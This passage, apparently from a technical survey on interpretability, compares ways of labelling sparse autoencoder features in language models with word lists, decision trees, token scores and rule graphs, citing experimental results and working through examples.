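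Whether a feature separates a word's senses depends partly on the layer. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words* with 1,112 pairs of sentences that share a word, such as "space". The word has the same meaning in half of the pairs and different meanings in the rest. For each pair, they checked whether the word's most active autoencoder feature was the same in both sentences. In GPT-2 small, different meanings led to different features more often from about layer 6 onwards. A feature for "space" in an early layer is therefore more likely to activate whatever the word's sense, so the one-word list *space* may describe it correctly.

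Minegishi and colleagues point out that an autoencoder with random activations would separate the senses almost perfectly by this measure, because it would rarely give any two sentences the same feature. The score is therefore meaningful only if sentences with the same meaning also tend to share a feature.

### Tone, format and position

Some features respond to a property of the text that only correlates with certain words. For example, a feature might be active on recipes because of their format, a list of quantities followed by numbered steps. A tree would probably return *tablespoon, oven, minutes*, and readers would conclude that the feature is about cooking. Testing the feature on essays about food and on assembly instructions laid out like a recipe would show whether it responds to the topic or the format.

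Some of the supposed reasoning features that Ma and colleagues tested responded to the formal framing of academic exercises, in phrases such as "The problem asks". A tree might label one of these features *problem, asks*, which sounds like a feature for difficulties or requests. Tone is even harder to label, because it often shows in many weak clues. A tree with seven words can use only a few of these clues, so its recall will be low even if every word in the list is a fair example.

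Features that respond to a token's position produce the most misleading word lists. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) found neurons that are active in certain ranges of positions regardless of the text. In the second layer of the smallest model they studied, ten such neurons together covered every position in the input.

If a feature is active only on the first few tokens, the any-token rule counts every text as active, so the tree has nothing to separate and returns an empty list. If a feature is active only after token 500, it is active on exactly the long texts, and the tree selects words that are more common in long texts than in short ones. It might return *however, although*, which would wrongly suggest that the feature is about weighing arguments. Cutting all texts to the same length exposes the error, because the feature is then active on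 all of them or none.

Autoencoder features whose activity depends strongly on position are rare. EleutherAI found that they made up less than 0.1% of the features in any layer of GPT-2.

### Features with unrelated triggers

A tree can describe a feature with two unrelated triggers fairly well, because each trigger can have its own branch, but a list of the tree's words can again mislead readers. If a feature is active on football reports and on news about rising prices, the list might be *goal, inflation*, which most readers would take to mean a central bank's inflation goal. Writing "or" between the words helps, and so does counting how many active texts contain both.

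The word list may also leave out the rarer trigger. If 95 of 100 active texts are about football and five are about prices, pruning may well remove "inflation", and a list of football words could still have a recall of 95%. The label would look excellent but leave out the feature's second meaning. Reading the active texts that the tree misses is a quick way to catch this. If they share a different theme, the feature probably has another trigger.

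### How many features are lexical

In the same 2023 study, Voita and colleagues made an early count of neurons that detect particular tokens. They recorded when neurons were active in the OPT language models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights, on more than five million tokens. They called a neuron a token detector if at most five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and the neuron was active at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens occurred.

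In the largest model, 5,351 of about 2.4 million neurons of this kind were token detectors, well under 1%. Most detectors respond to forms of a single word, such as "title", "titles" and "Title", or "he", "him" and "himself". These are close to ideal for a word list. A tree over lower-case words could label the last example *he or him or himself* and make few mistakes. Different layers mostly detect different tokens. No layer detects more than 1,500 tokens, but the model as a whole detects over 10,000.

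Autoencoder features seem to depend on single tokens much more often. *Tokenized SAEs* estimates that 35–45% of the features in a widely used set for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and that almost 70% reconstruct common pairs. The paper attributes this to the training data, in which some short sequences are more than a million times as frequent as others. An autoencoder can greatly reduce its average error by memorising the frequent ones.

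Its remedy is a table with one learned vector for each token in the vocabulary. The decoder adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b} + \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{u}_t$$

Here **u**ₜ is the vector for token *t*, and the other symbols are the same as in the standard autoencoder. The features no longer have to identify the token, so they can represent what the context adds. In the new autoencoders, fewer than 5% of features were strongly active on any single token presented alone. In a blind comparison of only 20 features per autoencoder, average feature complexity rose from 1.7 to 3.0 for one design, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep meaning). If this result holds in larger samples, word lists will be able to describe fewer features in autoencoders of this type. The table hardly needs labels, because each entry belongs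 to a known token.

*Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined many more features, 3.9 million from six language models, and found a far lower count. A feature counted only if one complete word, in any of its forms, accounted for at least 60% of its 20 strongest activations. The gap between the highest activation and the next highest also had to be at least 30% of the highest.

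In GPT-2 small, 364 of 294,912 features (0.12%) passed, 91% of them in the first layer. Cho and colleagues report 1.48% because they divide the count for all 12 layers by the number of features in one layer. Their figures for two larger models, 0.47% for Gemma-2-2B and 0.14% for Gemma-2-9B, use the same calculation and would shrink even more if corrected.

The definition accounts for much of the low count. Dropping the requirement for a complete word raises the number in GPT-2 small from 364 to 4,227, so most of the features that meet the other conditions respond to fragments of words. The rule about the highest activation is also odd for this purpose because, as written, it would reject a feature that is equally active every time its word occurs, even though such a feature is about as lexical as possible.

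These results are compatible with the finding that a single token can activate 76% of features at one layer of GPT-2 small, because the tests measure different things. A general football feature would pass the easier test if "striker" activates it on its own, but would fail the stricter one because "league" and "goal" activate it too. A tree could describe this feature well with a handful of words, so neither figure measures the share of features a word list can describe. To measure that, we would have to fit trees to a random sample of features and report how many reach a given F1 on unseen texts. Even a high share would not show that the network had learned much, since randomly initialised transformers also produce one-word features.

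Another way to recognise a lexical feature is to replace the context with random tokens. EleutherAI took features whose strongest activations involved at most 20 different tokens and put each token among 19 random ones. A feature that is still active in most of these scrambled sentences doesn't need a meaningful context. Early layers of GPT-2 had a substantial share of such features. The same test would work for a word list. For *stop, don't, won't*, scrambling would keep the words but usually separate "stop" from the contractions, so the feature would seldom be active.

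### Whether the network uses single-token features

A feature can respond to one word without having much effect on what the network does. To measure this effect, Cho and colleagues removed one feature at a time by subtracting its contribution from the token's vector. They then ran the rest of the network and measured the change in the logit of the feature's own word. The logit is the score that the network converts into a probability for the next token. For comparison, they removed other features with similar activations.

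In 178 of 208 layers, across seven combinations of model and autoencoder, removing a single-token feature lowered its word's logit by significantly more than removing the comparison features did. The effect was much larger in later layers. In Gemma-2-2B with one type of autoencoder, the average change in the logit was −0.020 in the first quarter of the layers and −0.262 in the last quarter. Removing early features had a smaller direct effect on the output but disrupted the following layers more.

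The paper calls these features causally necessary, which is too strong for most of them. About half of the features tested are for nouns that name ordinary things and ideas, and removing one of these lowered the word's logit by only 0.063 on average. If the other logits stay the same, this reduces the word's odds by about 6%. Removing a feature for numbers or digits lowered the logit by 0.522 on average, which reduces the odds by about 41%.

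The results also depend on the autoencoder. For the two models with LlamaScope autoencoders, the word's rank at the same layer stayed within twice its original value for 96–98% of features, so other features evidently carried much of the same information. For Gemma-2 models with GemmaScope autoencoders, the figure was 62–71%. Two features could therefore have the same one-word list but differ greatly in importance.

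Among the neurons that Voita and colleagues studied, more than 80% of token detectors push the network's output away from the token that activates them, perhaps because the network must stop representing the current token and start predicting the next one. A list such as *he, him, himself* describes when such a neuron is active, but would be a wrong description of its effect on the output.

### Why autoencoders favour words

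Uneven training data may not be the only reason that autoencoders learn so many lexical features. Ma and colleagues offer a mathematical argument based on the penalty for activity. They suppose that texts showing some behaviour, such as reasoning, share a fixed cue like the word "wait" but otherwise vary a lot in wording. The vector for such a text is:

$$\mathbf{h} = a\,\mathbf{v}_1 + b\,\mathbf{g}$$

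Here **v**₁ is the direction of the cue and **g** is a random vector spread evenly over *k* − 1 other directions, with an average squared length of 1. The numbers *a* and *b* set the strength of each part. In this model, the penalty λ shrinks the coefficient for each direction by λ/2 and removes any coefficient smaller than λ/2.

The cue survives because it is concentrated in one direction. Let *a* and *b* both be 1, and let the varying part have 100 directions, so that its typical coefficient is 0.1. With λ = 0.4, the penalty reduces the cue from 1 to 0.8 but removes most of the other coefficients. Ma and colleagues prove that the share of the varying part's squared length that remains is, on average, at most

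$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\;\frac{e^{-u^2/2}}{u}, \qquad u = \frac{\lambda\sqrt{k-1}}{2b}$$

In the example, *u* is 2 and the limit is about 5%. The argument assumes that the autoencoder has a perfect set of directions, so it shows how the penalty works rather than what training will produce. It also assumes that the behaviour is spread over many directions. If the network represented reasoning in a single direction, the penalty would not favour removing it.

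### Features that are active on many tokens

Word lists are least useful for dense features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (Sun, Stolfo and colleagues, 2025) defines these as features active on more than 10% of tokens. If a feature were active on exactly 10% of tokens at random, only about one in 38,000 texts of 100 tokens would contain no active token. The any-token rule would then leave almost no inactive texts to learn from. Mean activations, or a table with one row per token, would at least give the tree a target that varies.

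Some dense features depend on the class of a word rather than the word itself. Sun and colleagues recorded dense features in Gemma 2 2B on 10,000 sentences whose parts of speech were known, and tried to predict each feature's activity from whether the token was a noun, verb, adjective or adverb. For many dense features in early layers, the area under the curve was about 0.8. With a yes-or-no predictor, this is the average of the share of active tokens that belong to one of these four classes and the share of inactive tokens that don't. Single parts of speech, such as verbs, usually predicted activity less well.

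No short word list could describe a class of thousands of words. A tree that split on "city", "house" and "run" would have poor recall, and its label would wrongly suggest a shared theme. Adding part-of-speech columns, as Mu and Andreas did for their formulas, would let a token-level tree identify the class with one split.

Other dense features track the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. The most difficult ones seem to change meaning from text to text. Two opposite features at layer 12 seemed to separate facts about a casino from its search for a buyer in one passage, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues strengthened features like these and had a language model judge whether the network's continuation resembled earlier examples of the feature's activity. The judge was undecided 2–5% of the time when the examples came from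 the same text, and 53–80% of the time when they came from other texts.

If this interpretation is right, such a feature has no fixed vocabulary. No words would predict it well across many texts, so a low F1 would be the correct outcome for a tree fitted to them. But Sun and colleagues can't rule out that the features represent some general property that is hard to put into words, and they explained fewer than half of the dense features they found.

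For some features, the output is easier to describe than the input. EleutherAI describes a feature that is active on function words and punctuation but makes "she" and "her" more likely to come next. A tree would list the function words, and a reader could not tell from that label that the feature had anything to do with women. In the last layer that Sun and colleagues examined, about a fifth of the dense features raised or lowered the probability of tokens that begin with a particular letter.

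### Autoencoders trained on longer passages

One response to the excess of lexical features is to train autoencoders on whole passages. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, averaged a language model's vectors over chunks of 32 to 512 tokens and trained autoencoders on the averages. Their Mean-Chunk version reconstructs each chunk's average, while Cross-Chunk predicts the average of a neighbouring chunk. Predicting a neighbour rewards information the two chunks share, such as their subject, more than the exact wording of either.

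The evaluation used a sample of 1,000 features from each autoencoder and ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature counted as high-level if at least six of its passages shared a concept and no simple rule about wording or punctuation could explain the activations. Of the sampled Mean-Chunk features, 34.8% were high-level, compared with 17.2% for a token-level autoencoder trained on the same data. The remaining 65.2% are not necessarily lexical, because features with no clear pattern also fail the test.

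The clearest difference was in detecting backtracking, where a writer abandons one plan and tries another. Writers can backtrack without the usual cue word "wait", as in "The route is blocked; let's return and try another". The word also appears where there is no backtracking, as in "Please wait by the entrance". When Wang and colleagues removed such cues from passages but kept the change of plan, the Mean-Chunk feature still detected 66% of them, while the features from two token-level autoencoders detected under 5%. Across several kinds of reasoning, a token-level autoencoder did best on the original passages, which suggests that the cues help detection when they are present.

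Chunk-level features are convenient for trees because each passage already has one activation, but their labels would be harder to trust. A tree for the backtracking feature would probably return *wait, instead, actually*, with a reasonable F1 on ordinary texts. The same list might also describe a token-level feature that responds only to those words. To tell the two features apart, we would have to test them on passages without the listed words.

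Features that represent subjects raise the same problem. In another test, Wang and colleagues used pairs of chunks from the same document that shared at most 10% of their combined vocabulary. Cross-Chunk placed the correct partner among its top five candidates 77.0% of the time, compared with 64.1% for the best token-level autoencoder. A feature that connects passages with so few shared words would need a long word list, and a short list would give only examples.

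### Feature absorption

A feature with a clear meaning can still be inactive on some words that should activate it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this "feature absorption" in *A is for Absorption*. It happens when one feature represents a general property and another represents a narrower case that always has that property. On tokens that fit the narrower case, the narrower feature also represents the general property, and the general feature stays inactive.

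The main example from Chanin and colleagues is a feature in Gemma-2-2B for tokens that start with S. It has an F1 of 0.81 and is active on most such tokens, but not on "short", which has its own feature. They found that the direction of the "short" feature contains a small component for "starts with S". The "short" feature is about five times as active on "short" as the general feature would normally be, so it contributes about as much "starts with S" information. Removing the "short" feature made the model much worse at identifying the word's first letter, but had little effect if they first took the "starts with S" component out of it.

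The penalty for activity explains why this happens. Suppose the general and narrow properties have directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and both are present with strength 1. Two separate features would incur a penalty of λ(1 + 1) = 2λ. The sum of the two directions has length √2, so a single feature along it gives the same reconstruction with a penalty of only 1.41λ. The general feature is still needed for other tokens, but leaving it inactive on this one reduces the penalty by 0.59λ. Designs that keep only the *k* largest activations also favour absorption, because it frees one of the *k* places.

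Chanin and colleagues confirmed this on artificial data with four known properties. When the properties occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all of them. When one property occurred only together with another, the feature for the more general property became inactive exactly where the narrower property was present. They also found absorption in every real autoencoder they tested, including hundreds of public ones. There was more absorption in autoencoders that were larger or had fewer active features per token. They think their measure underestimates the problem, because it counts only cases where the general feature is completely inactive and a single other feature takes over.

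A decision tree could reveal absorption as a negative word, though this is an inference from how trees work, not a published result. The sport feature in the earlier example is inactive on tennis reports. Suppose that "match" occurs in 100 of 1,000 texts, 20 of which also contain "tennis", and that the feature is active on 78 of the 80 texts without "tennis" but only two of the 20 with it. After a split on "match", a split on "tennis" reduces impurity by 0.0245, almost three times as much as "career" did in the football tree. The label would be *match (without tennis)*.

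A list of the words with the highest activations would leave out "tennis". Since such a list leaves out nearly every word in the language, readers would have no reason to notice the omission and would assume that a feature for sport covers tennis.

But the tree will miss many cases. If a text mentions both tennis and football, the sport feature may be active on the football words, and the any-token rule counts the whole text as active. The tree would also miss the absorption of "short" in ordinary articles, since almost all of them contain another word that starts with S. For a feature like "starts with S", the table needs one row per token, and the tree needs a separate negative word for each absorbed token. Many of those tokens will be so rare that pruning removes them.

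A negative word can also have a more ordinary explanation, as "career" does in the football list. "Tennis" is suspicious because tennis is a sport and the word should count in favour of the label. To check, we can find another feature that is active on the tennis texts, fit a tree to it, and see whether "tennis" is a positive word in that tree. If the new feature's direction also contains a component of the sport feature's direction, and removing that component makes the network worse at recognising tennis as a sport, absorption is the likely explanation.

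## Comparison with other word lists and token rules

Most other ways to label a feature with words are simpler than a decision tree. They score each word separately and list the highest scorers. Some methods read tokens directly from the network's weights, and a few produce rules that keep word order, which a tree over word occurrences ignores.

### Word scores

The most familiar label is a list of the tokens on which the feature activates most strongly. A program runs the network on a collection of texts, records the feature's activation on every token, and ranks the tokens by their mean or maximum activation. This requires one pass through the texts, which a tree also needs. The method works only for features that have a value for each token.

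*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) prints such lists. For one feature, the five words are "ay", "Ay", "ay", "ay" and "Ay", so the list contains only two spellings of one syllable. For another feature, they are "Spinoza", "Chaucer", "Machiavelli", "Proust" and "Baudelaire". The overlap in meaning helps here, because readers could not tell from a single name that the feature covers writers and thinkers in general.

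These lists leave out context. For the "don't stop" feature described earlier, the list would contain "stop" but not "don't".

Average TF-IDF works on whole texts and doesn't need token activations. It looks for words that are frequent in the active texts but rare in the collection. In a common version, the weight of word *w* in text *d* and its score for the feature are:

$$\mathrm{tfidf}(w,d) = \mathrm{tf}(w,d)\,\ln\frac{N}{\mathrm{df}(w)}, \qquad s(w) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{d \in A}\mathrm{tfidf}(w,d)$$

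Here tf(*w*, *d*) is the number of times word *w* occurs in text *d*, df(*w*) is the number of texts that contain *w*, *N* is the number of texts in the collection, and *A* is the set of active texts.

In *Explanations that Transfer*, Bouchacourt and Brison (2026) used this method on features of medical texts, and a language model predicted activity from the resulting lists about as well as from written labels. They averaged over only ten texts per feature, the five passages and five search queries with the highest activations. One list was "bone, osteomyelitis, cells, bone grafts, recognised". "Recognised" is probably there by chance, since a word can get a high average by being prominent in only one or two of the ten texts. The method uses inactive texts only to judge how common a word is overall, so it can't identify negative words.

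A log-odds ratio compares active and inactive texts directly. If *a* of the *n*₁ active texts and *b* of the *n*₀ inactive texts contain the word, the ratio is:

$$\ell(w) = \ln\frac{(a+0.5)\,/\,(n_1-a+0.5)}{(b+0.5)\,/\,(n_0-b+0.5)}$$

The added halves prevent division by zero. The value is positive for words that are more common in active texts and negative for words that are less common. The calculation needs only four counts per word.

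The table shows these scores for four words from the football example, where 100 of 1,000 texts are active, assuming that no word occurs more than once in a text.

| Word | Active texts with it | Inactive texts with it | Average TF-IDF | Log-odds ratio | Log-odds ratio ÷ standard error | Decrease in impurity at the root |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| goal | 54 | 6 | 1.52 | 5.08 | 11.5 | 0.082 |
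| match | 53 | 7 | 1.49 | 4.90 | 11.7 | 0.078 |
| team | 70 | 80 | 1.33 | 3.16 | 12.8 | 0.047 |
| penalty | 5 | 0 | 0.26 | 4.64 | 3.1 | 0.008 |

The log-odds ratio ranks "penalty" far above "team", although "penalty" occurs in only 5% of the active texts. The usual remedy is to divide the ratio by its standard error, which is large for rare words. This moves "penalty" to the bottom but puts "team" first, even though most texts with "team" are inactive. Two people could therefore publish different ranked lists from the same counts, so they should always state which score they used.

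### KeyBERT keywords

The program KeyBERT finds keywords by meaning instead of by counting. According to *Automatic keyphrase extraction and annotation* (2026), it uses a language model to turn the text and each candidate phrase into vectors, then ranks the candidates by the cosine similarity between their vectors and the text's.

An undated tutorial, *Keyword extraction for fature descriptions*, adapts KeyBERT to sparse-autoencoder features. The program extracts keywords from each of the texts with the highest activations and merges those that are nearly identical in meaning. It also adds two-word combinations that are similar enough to the text. Each keyword then gets a score:

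$$\text{score}(w) = \bar{c}_w\,\ln(1 + n_w)$$

Here *c̄* is the keyword's average similarity to the texts it came from, and *n* is the number of those texts. With an average similarity of 0.5, a keyword from one text scores 0.35 and a keyword from ten texts scores 1.20. Finally, the program groups related keywords across texts and prints one from each group.

Some repetition remains after both rounds of merging. In the tutorial's illustration, a feature for reinforcement learning gets the label "reinforcement, reinforcement learning, reward optimization". The problem can be much worse without merging. *Unsupervised extraction of local and global keywords from a single text* (2023) applied KeyBERT to *Anna Karenina* and found only nine different keywords in the 100 highest-scoring two-word phrases, including "anna", "karenina" and "karenins". A novel is a hard test for a method that compares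 each phrase with a single vector for the whole text, and news articles should give better results.

The more basic limitation is that KeyBERT measures how well a word represents a text and uses the feature only to select texts. If a feature is active on quotation marks and most quotations in the sample come from political news, KeyBERT would return words about politics. It would not detect that the feature is inactive on many political articles, because it uses no texts where the feature is inactive.

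### Near-duplicates and exceptions

All of these methods score each word separately, while a tree-fitting program chooses each word given the words already in the tree. Suppose that 48 of the 60 texts with "match" also contain "goal", and that six of the other 12 are active. At the root, "match" reduces impurity by 0.078. After the split on "goal", it reduces impurity by only 0.005 among the remaining 940 texts, because "goal" has already accounted for most of the active texts that contain "match". "League" reduces impurity by 0.047 there, so the program chooses it next, although a ranking would still have "match" near the top.

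The same procedure lets a tree show exceptions. Suppose "career" occurs in 50 texts and five of them (10%) are active, the same share as in the whole collection. Its log-odds ratio is then almost zero, so no ranking would list it. But none of the five texts with both "career" and "goal" is active, so the tree lists "career" as a negative word after the split on "goal".

Rankings also have advantages over trees. A reader will recognise a theme faster from a ranking such as "goal, match, striker, penalty" than from a tree that uses "goal" and "league". Rankings are also more stable, because replacing one text changes each score only slightly. The two work well together, since the tree gives the rule and a ranking can supply a few substitutes for each word in it.

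The two kinds of list shouldn't be judged by the same measure of quality. Topic models, which find recurring themes in collections of texts, usually describe each theme by its most probable words. Joh and Yu (2026) note in *Beyond Top Words* that the standard coherence measures for these lists check whether the top words occur together. A list of near-synonyms from the same texts scores well, but a tree's list would tend to score badly because the program often chooses a word that occurs where the earlier words don't.

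### A sparse linear model

A sparse linear model uses the same presence table as the tree and also takes the other words into account. For a yes-or-no target, it estimates the probability *p* that a text is active from a weighted sum:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j x_j$$

Here *x*ⱼ is 1 if word *j* occurs in the text and 0 otherwise. The fitting program minimises the prediction error plus a penalty of λ∑|βⱼ|. The penalty sets most of the weights βⱼ to exactly zero. The words with non-zero weights form the label, and the sign of each weight shows whether its word raises or lowers the prediction. Fitting the model is fast, and cross-validation can choose λ just as it chooses the size of a tree.

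The penalty discourages the model from keeping near-duplicate words. If "goal" and "match" occur in almost the same texts, the model often keeps only the one that fits slightly better, so its word list can be as unstable as a tree's.

A linear model gives each word the same weight in every text, so it can't make "career" matter only when "goal" is present. The football tree predicts that a text with "league" and "career" is active, but that adding "goal" makes it inactive. No linear model over these three words can reproduce all of the tree's predictions. The tree predicts that a text with only "goal" is active, so "goal" must have a positive weight, and adding it can never make an active text inactive. The linear model is probably more sensible here, since a text with all three words is more likely to be about football than about personal ambitions.

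A linear model is better suited to features such as tone that have many weak clues. It can add up the evidence from 40 words, none of which is reliable alone, but the resulting label has 40 weights. Trees have an advantage when the effect of one condition depends strongly on others. Singh and colleagues found this in Othello, where trees predicted neurons better than a sparse linear model. Words probably interact less strongly than the squares of a game board, so both methods are worth fitting and comparing by F1 at the same number of words.

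### Token lists from the weights

A program can also find tokens for a feature without running the network on any texts. Each token has a vector that the network uses as input, and each autoencoder feature has a direction in the same space, so the program lists the tokens whose vectors are closest to the feature's direction.

This simple version fails, as mwatkins (2024), in *Exploring SAE features in LLMs with definition trees and token lists*, explains. The same hundred or so tokens appear near the top for almost any direction, because they lie close to the average of all token vectors. The post's solution is to rank tokens by the lowest value of:

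$$\frac{(\text{cosine distance from the feature's direction})^m}{\text{cosine distance from the average token vector}}$$

Dividing by the distance from the average moves tokens that appear everywhere lower in the list. The user chooses the exponent *m*, and a higher value gives more weight to closeness to the feature.

The method works well for features that respond to a specific word or string of letters. For a feature in the first layer of Gemma-2B that is active on "de", the lists mostly contained tokens with those letters. Another list included the words for December in Russian, Arabic and Polish. The method worked less well for a feature at layer 10 that seems to be active on years written as numbers. Its lists contained "years", "decades" and "historic" but no numerals. A commenter suggested that a token such as "94" is not close to the feature's direction by itself, because the feature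 depends on context that makes the number a year. A tree would have a related problem, since it would need a separate question for every year.

These lists take little compute to produce, and they can be produced even for features that were never active in a sample of texts, which a tree can't label. But a list for such a feature is only a guess, and getting a good list often required some experimenting with the settings. When someone tries several settings and keeps the list that looks most relevant, that list is no longer independent evidence of what the feature means.

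### What triggers a feature and what it causes

A feature's direction for reading can differ from its direction for writing. The encoder weights determine when the feature is active, and the decoder direction determines what it adds to the network's vectors. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, therefore compute two lists for each feature. With the encoder weights **w**ᵢ and decoder direction **d**ᵢ from earlier, the scores of token *v* are:

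$$r_i(v) = \mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{e}_v, \qquad p_i(v) = \mathrm{norm}(\mathbf{d}_i) \cdot \mathbf{o}_v$$

Here **e**ᵥ is the token's input vector, **o**ᵥ is the vector the network uses to calculate the token's output score, and norm is the rescaling the network applies just before its output. A high *r* means the token tends to activate the feature, and a high *p* means the feature makes the token more likely to come next.

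The tokens that activate a feature often need to differ from the tokens it promotes, because the network's task is to predict the next token. For example, a feature active on "San" would be useful if it promoted "Francisco", but promoting "San" again would usually be a mistake. A tree over word occurrences predicts only activations, so its word list should be compared with the list of activating tokens. EleutherAI found a feature that is active on function words but promotes "she" and "her". A tree would miss these promoted words, but the output list would show them.

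The difference between the lists depends on the network's design and on the layer. Liu and Deng counted a list as coherent if its ten highest tokens had similar spellings and similar vectors, and if the scores were concentrated on a few tokens. In Llama 3.1 8B, which has separate input and output vectors, many features in the first layers had coherent trigger lists, but almost none did after the first third of the network. The share of features with coherent output lists rose from nearly zero in the first layers to more than 50% in the last. Gemma 2 uses the same vectors for input and output, and its autoencoders have closely aligned encoder and decoder directions. Both kinds of list were therefore coherent in similar layers, most often near the beginning and the end.

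The trends are more informative than the percentages. Liu and Deng set each cut-off at the median for one chosen layer, so a different layer or percentile would change the totals. The spelling requirement also favours lists of variants such as "http", "HTTP" and "https". A list such as "goal, league, striker" could fail it even if the list described the feature well.

To check the output lists, Liu and Deng set features with coherent lists to zero and measured the change in the output score of each feature's highest-ranked token. They compared each feature with another of similar strength that was active on the same token but had no coherent list. Depending on the model and layer, the feature with the coherent list produced the larger change in 88–100% of pairs. The median change was 0.8–7.1 for these features and 0.02–0.13 for the comparison features. The output lists therefore describe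 a real effect, at least on the texts where the features are most active. The test does not validate the trigger lists, because setting a feature to zero does not show what activates it.

Some features have effects that no token list can describe. Liu and Deng found features that mainly influence which earlier tokens the next layer draws information from. A tree might still predict when such a feature is active, but the words in the tree would not show what the feature does.

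### Neuron to Graph

Rules about sequences of tokens can describe features that depend on order. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, extract such rules automatically from the 20 texts that most strongly activate a neuron, using ten to build the rules and ten to test them. An invented neuron that is active on "stop" in "don't stop" shows how the method works:

1. Prune the text. The program finds the token with the highest activation, here "stop", and removes everything after it. It then keeps only as many of the preceding tokens as it needs to preserve half of the activation. If "stop" alone has an activation of 0.3 and "don't stop" has 3.8, compared with 4.0 in the full text, the program keeps "don't stop".

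2. Measure the importance of each remaining token by replacing it with a blank. If the activation is *a* before and *a*′ after, the importance is 1 − *a*′/*a*. Without "don't", the activation falls from 3.8 to 0.3, so the importance is 0.92.

3. Create variations. A small language model, DistilBERT, suggests likely replacements for the important tokens, such as "won't", "can't" and "will". The program keeps each new text that preserves at least half of the activation, which would exclude "will stop".

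4. Build the rules. Starting from "stop", the program works backwards through each text and stores the important tokens in a branching structure. Unimportant tokens become placeholders that match anything.

The result has "stop" at the top, with branches for "don't", "won't" and "can't". It predicts activity on "stop" only when one of the three comes directly before it. The list *stop, don't, won't* could not express this condition. However, each placeholder matches exactly one token, so "don't ever stop" needs its own branch. The drawn version of the graph omits the placeholders, so readers can't see this restriction.

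Foote and colleagues built graphs for all 18,432 neurons in a six-layer language model. This took about 48 hours on one graphics processor, or nine seconds per neuron. They compared the graphs with two simple predictors. The token lookup lists every token that activated the neuron in the ten texts used to build its graph, and predicts activity wherever one of those tokens appears. The sequence lookup also requires the preceding five tokens to match.

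| Layer | Method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| First | Token lookup | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| First | Sequence lookup | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Third | Neuron to Graph | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.55 |
| Third | Token lookup | 0.29 | 0.85 | 0.37 |
| Third | Sequence lookup | 0.93 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Sixth | Neuron to Graph | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
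| Sixth | Token lookup | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Sixth | Sequence lookup | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

The token lookup finds most activations but has many false alarms. Adding context raises precision considerably in all three layers, but more than half of the graph's predictions of activity in the last layer are still wrong. Neurons in later layers tend to respond to ideas that many different tokens can express, and ten texts contain only a few of those tokens. *N2G* (Foote, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), a shorter version of the work, found the same decline across layers in a random sample of 50 neurons per layer, with F1 falling from 0.74 to 0.42.

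These scores aren't comparable with a tree's F1 on ordinary texts. All the test texts were among the 20 with the highest activations, so the experiment doesn't show how often a graph would predict activity in texts where the neuron is inactive. Foote and colleagues also counted a neuron as active only when its activation exceeded half its maximum, and chose a type of network whose neurons are easier to interpret than most.

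The graphs are easy to search and compare. The researchers searched for graphs in which the same token appears both as a trigger and as context, and found a neuron that seems to respond to repeated sequences of any kind. No word list could describe such a neuron. They also found 60 pairs of neurons whose triggers and contexts overlapped by more than 90%. Word lists from trees would allow similar searches if the searches accounted for interchangeable words.

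### Neuron to Graph for features of whole texts

In *Interpret and Control Dense Retrieval with Sparse Latent Features*, Kang, Wang and Xiong (2024) applied Neuron to Graph to features of text embeddings used in search. The method requires an activation for each token, but these features have only one per text, so they ran the network on longer and longer openings of each text and recorded the activation each time. For every feature, they used the 512 texts with the highest activations. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, then turned each set of rules into a short description.

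The final labels are word lists, such as "cost, pricing, expenses, rates, income", so they lose the word order and context that the method was designed to preserve. One of the most active features for a passage about divorce lawyers' fees had the label "tennis, courts, wimbledon, justices, decisions" and apparently covers both tennis courts and courts of law. A tree that split on "court" would return a shorter, less informative list that could hide this double meaning.

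Kang and colleagues evaluated the features mainly by how well they supported search. In their examples, strengthening a chosen feature moved the results towards its subject, but this tests the feature's label only indirectly. Anyone using these lists as labels should also measure how well they predict activations on new texts.

### Skip-gram and absence rules

Neuron to Graph learns rules by changing texts and observing the result. Friedman and colleagues derive theirs from the weights of attention heads, the parts of a language model that combine information from different positions. At each position, a head takes a weighted average over the current and earlier tokens. For an output feature with encoder weights **u**, the activation at position *t* is approximately:

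$$f(t) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\sum_{i \le t} a_{t,i}\,v_i\right)$$

Here *a* is the share of attention that position *t* gives to token *i*, and *v* measures how much that token raises or lowers the feature. The shares add up to 1.

In a skip-gram rule, the feature is active when one token occurs somewhere before another, as with "If" followed later by "then". This rule arises when "then" attends strongly to "If" and "If" has a positive *v*. An absence rule arises when a third token draws attention away from the first and has a negative *v*. For example, one feature is active on "com" after "://", as in a web address, but an earlier "twitter" suppresses it.

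An example with invented numbers shows why the suppression can be strong. Suppose "://" receives 80% of the attention and has a *v* of 1, while the other tokens have a *v* of 0, so the sum is 0.8. If "twitter" then receives half the attention, the share for "://" falls to 40%. If "twitter" has a *v* of −0.2, the sum falls to 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3.

To find skip-gram rules, Friedman and colleagues select the 100 input features that most increase the output feature and, for each of them, the 100 features that attend to it most, which gives 10,000 candidate pairs. They rank these either by weights alone or by estimated influence on a small set of texts. Recall rises with each added pair because the label has another way to predict activity. Ranking by influence reaches a given recall with fewer pairs but has lower precision. Later layers need more pairs and still have lower F1 scores.

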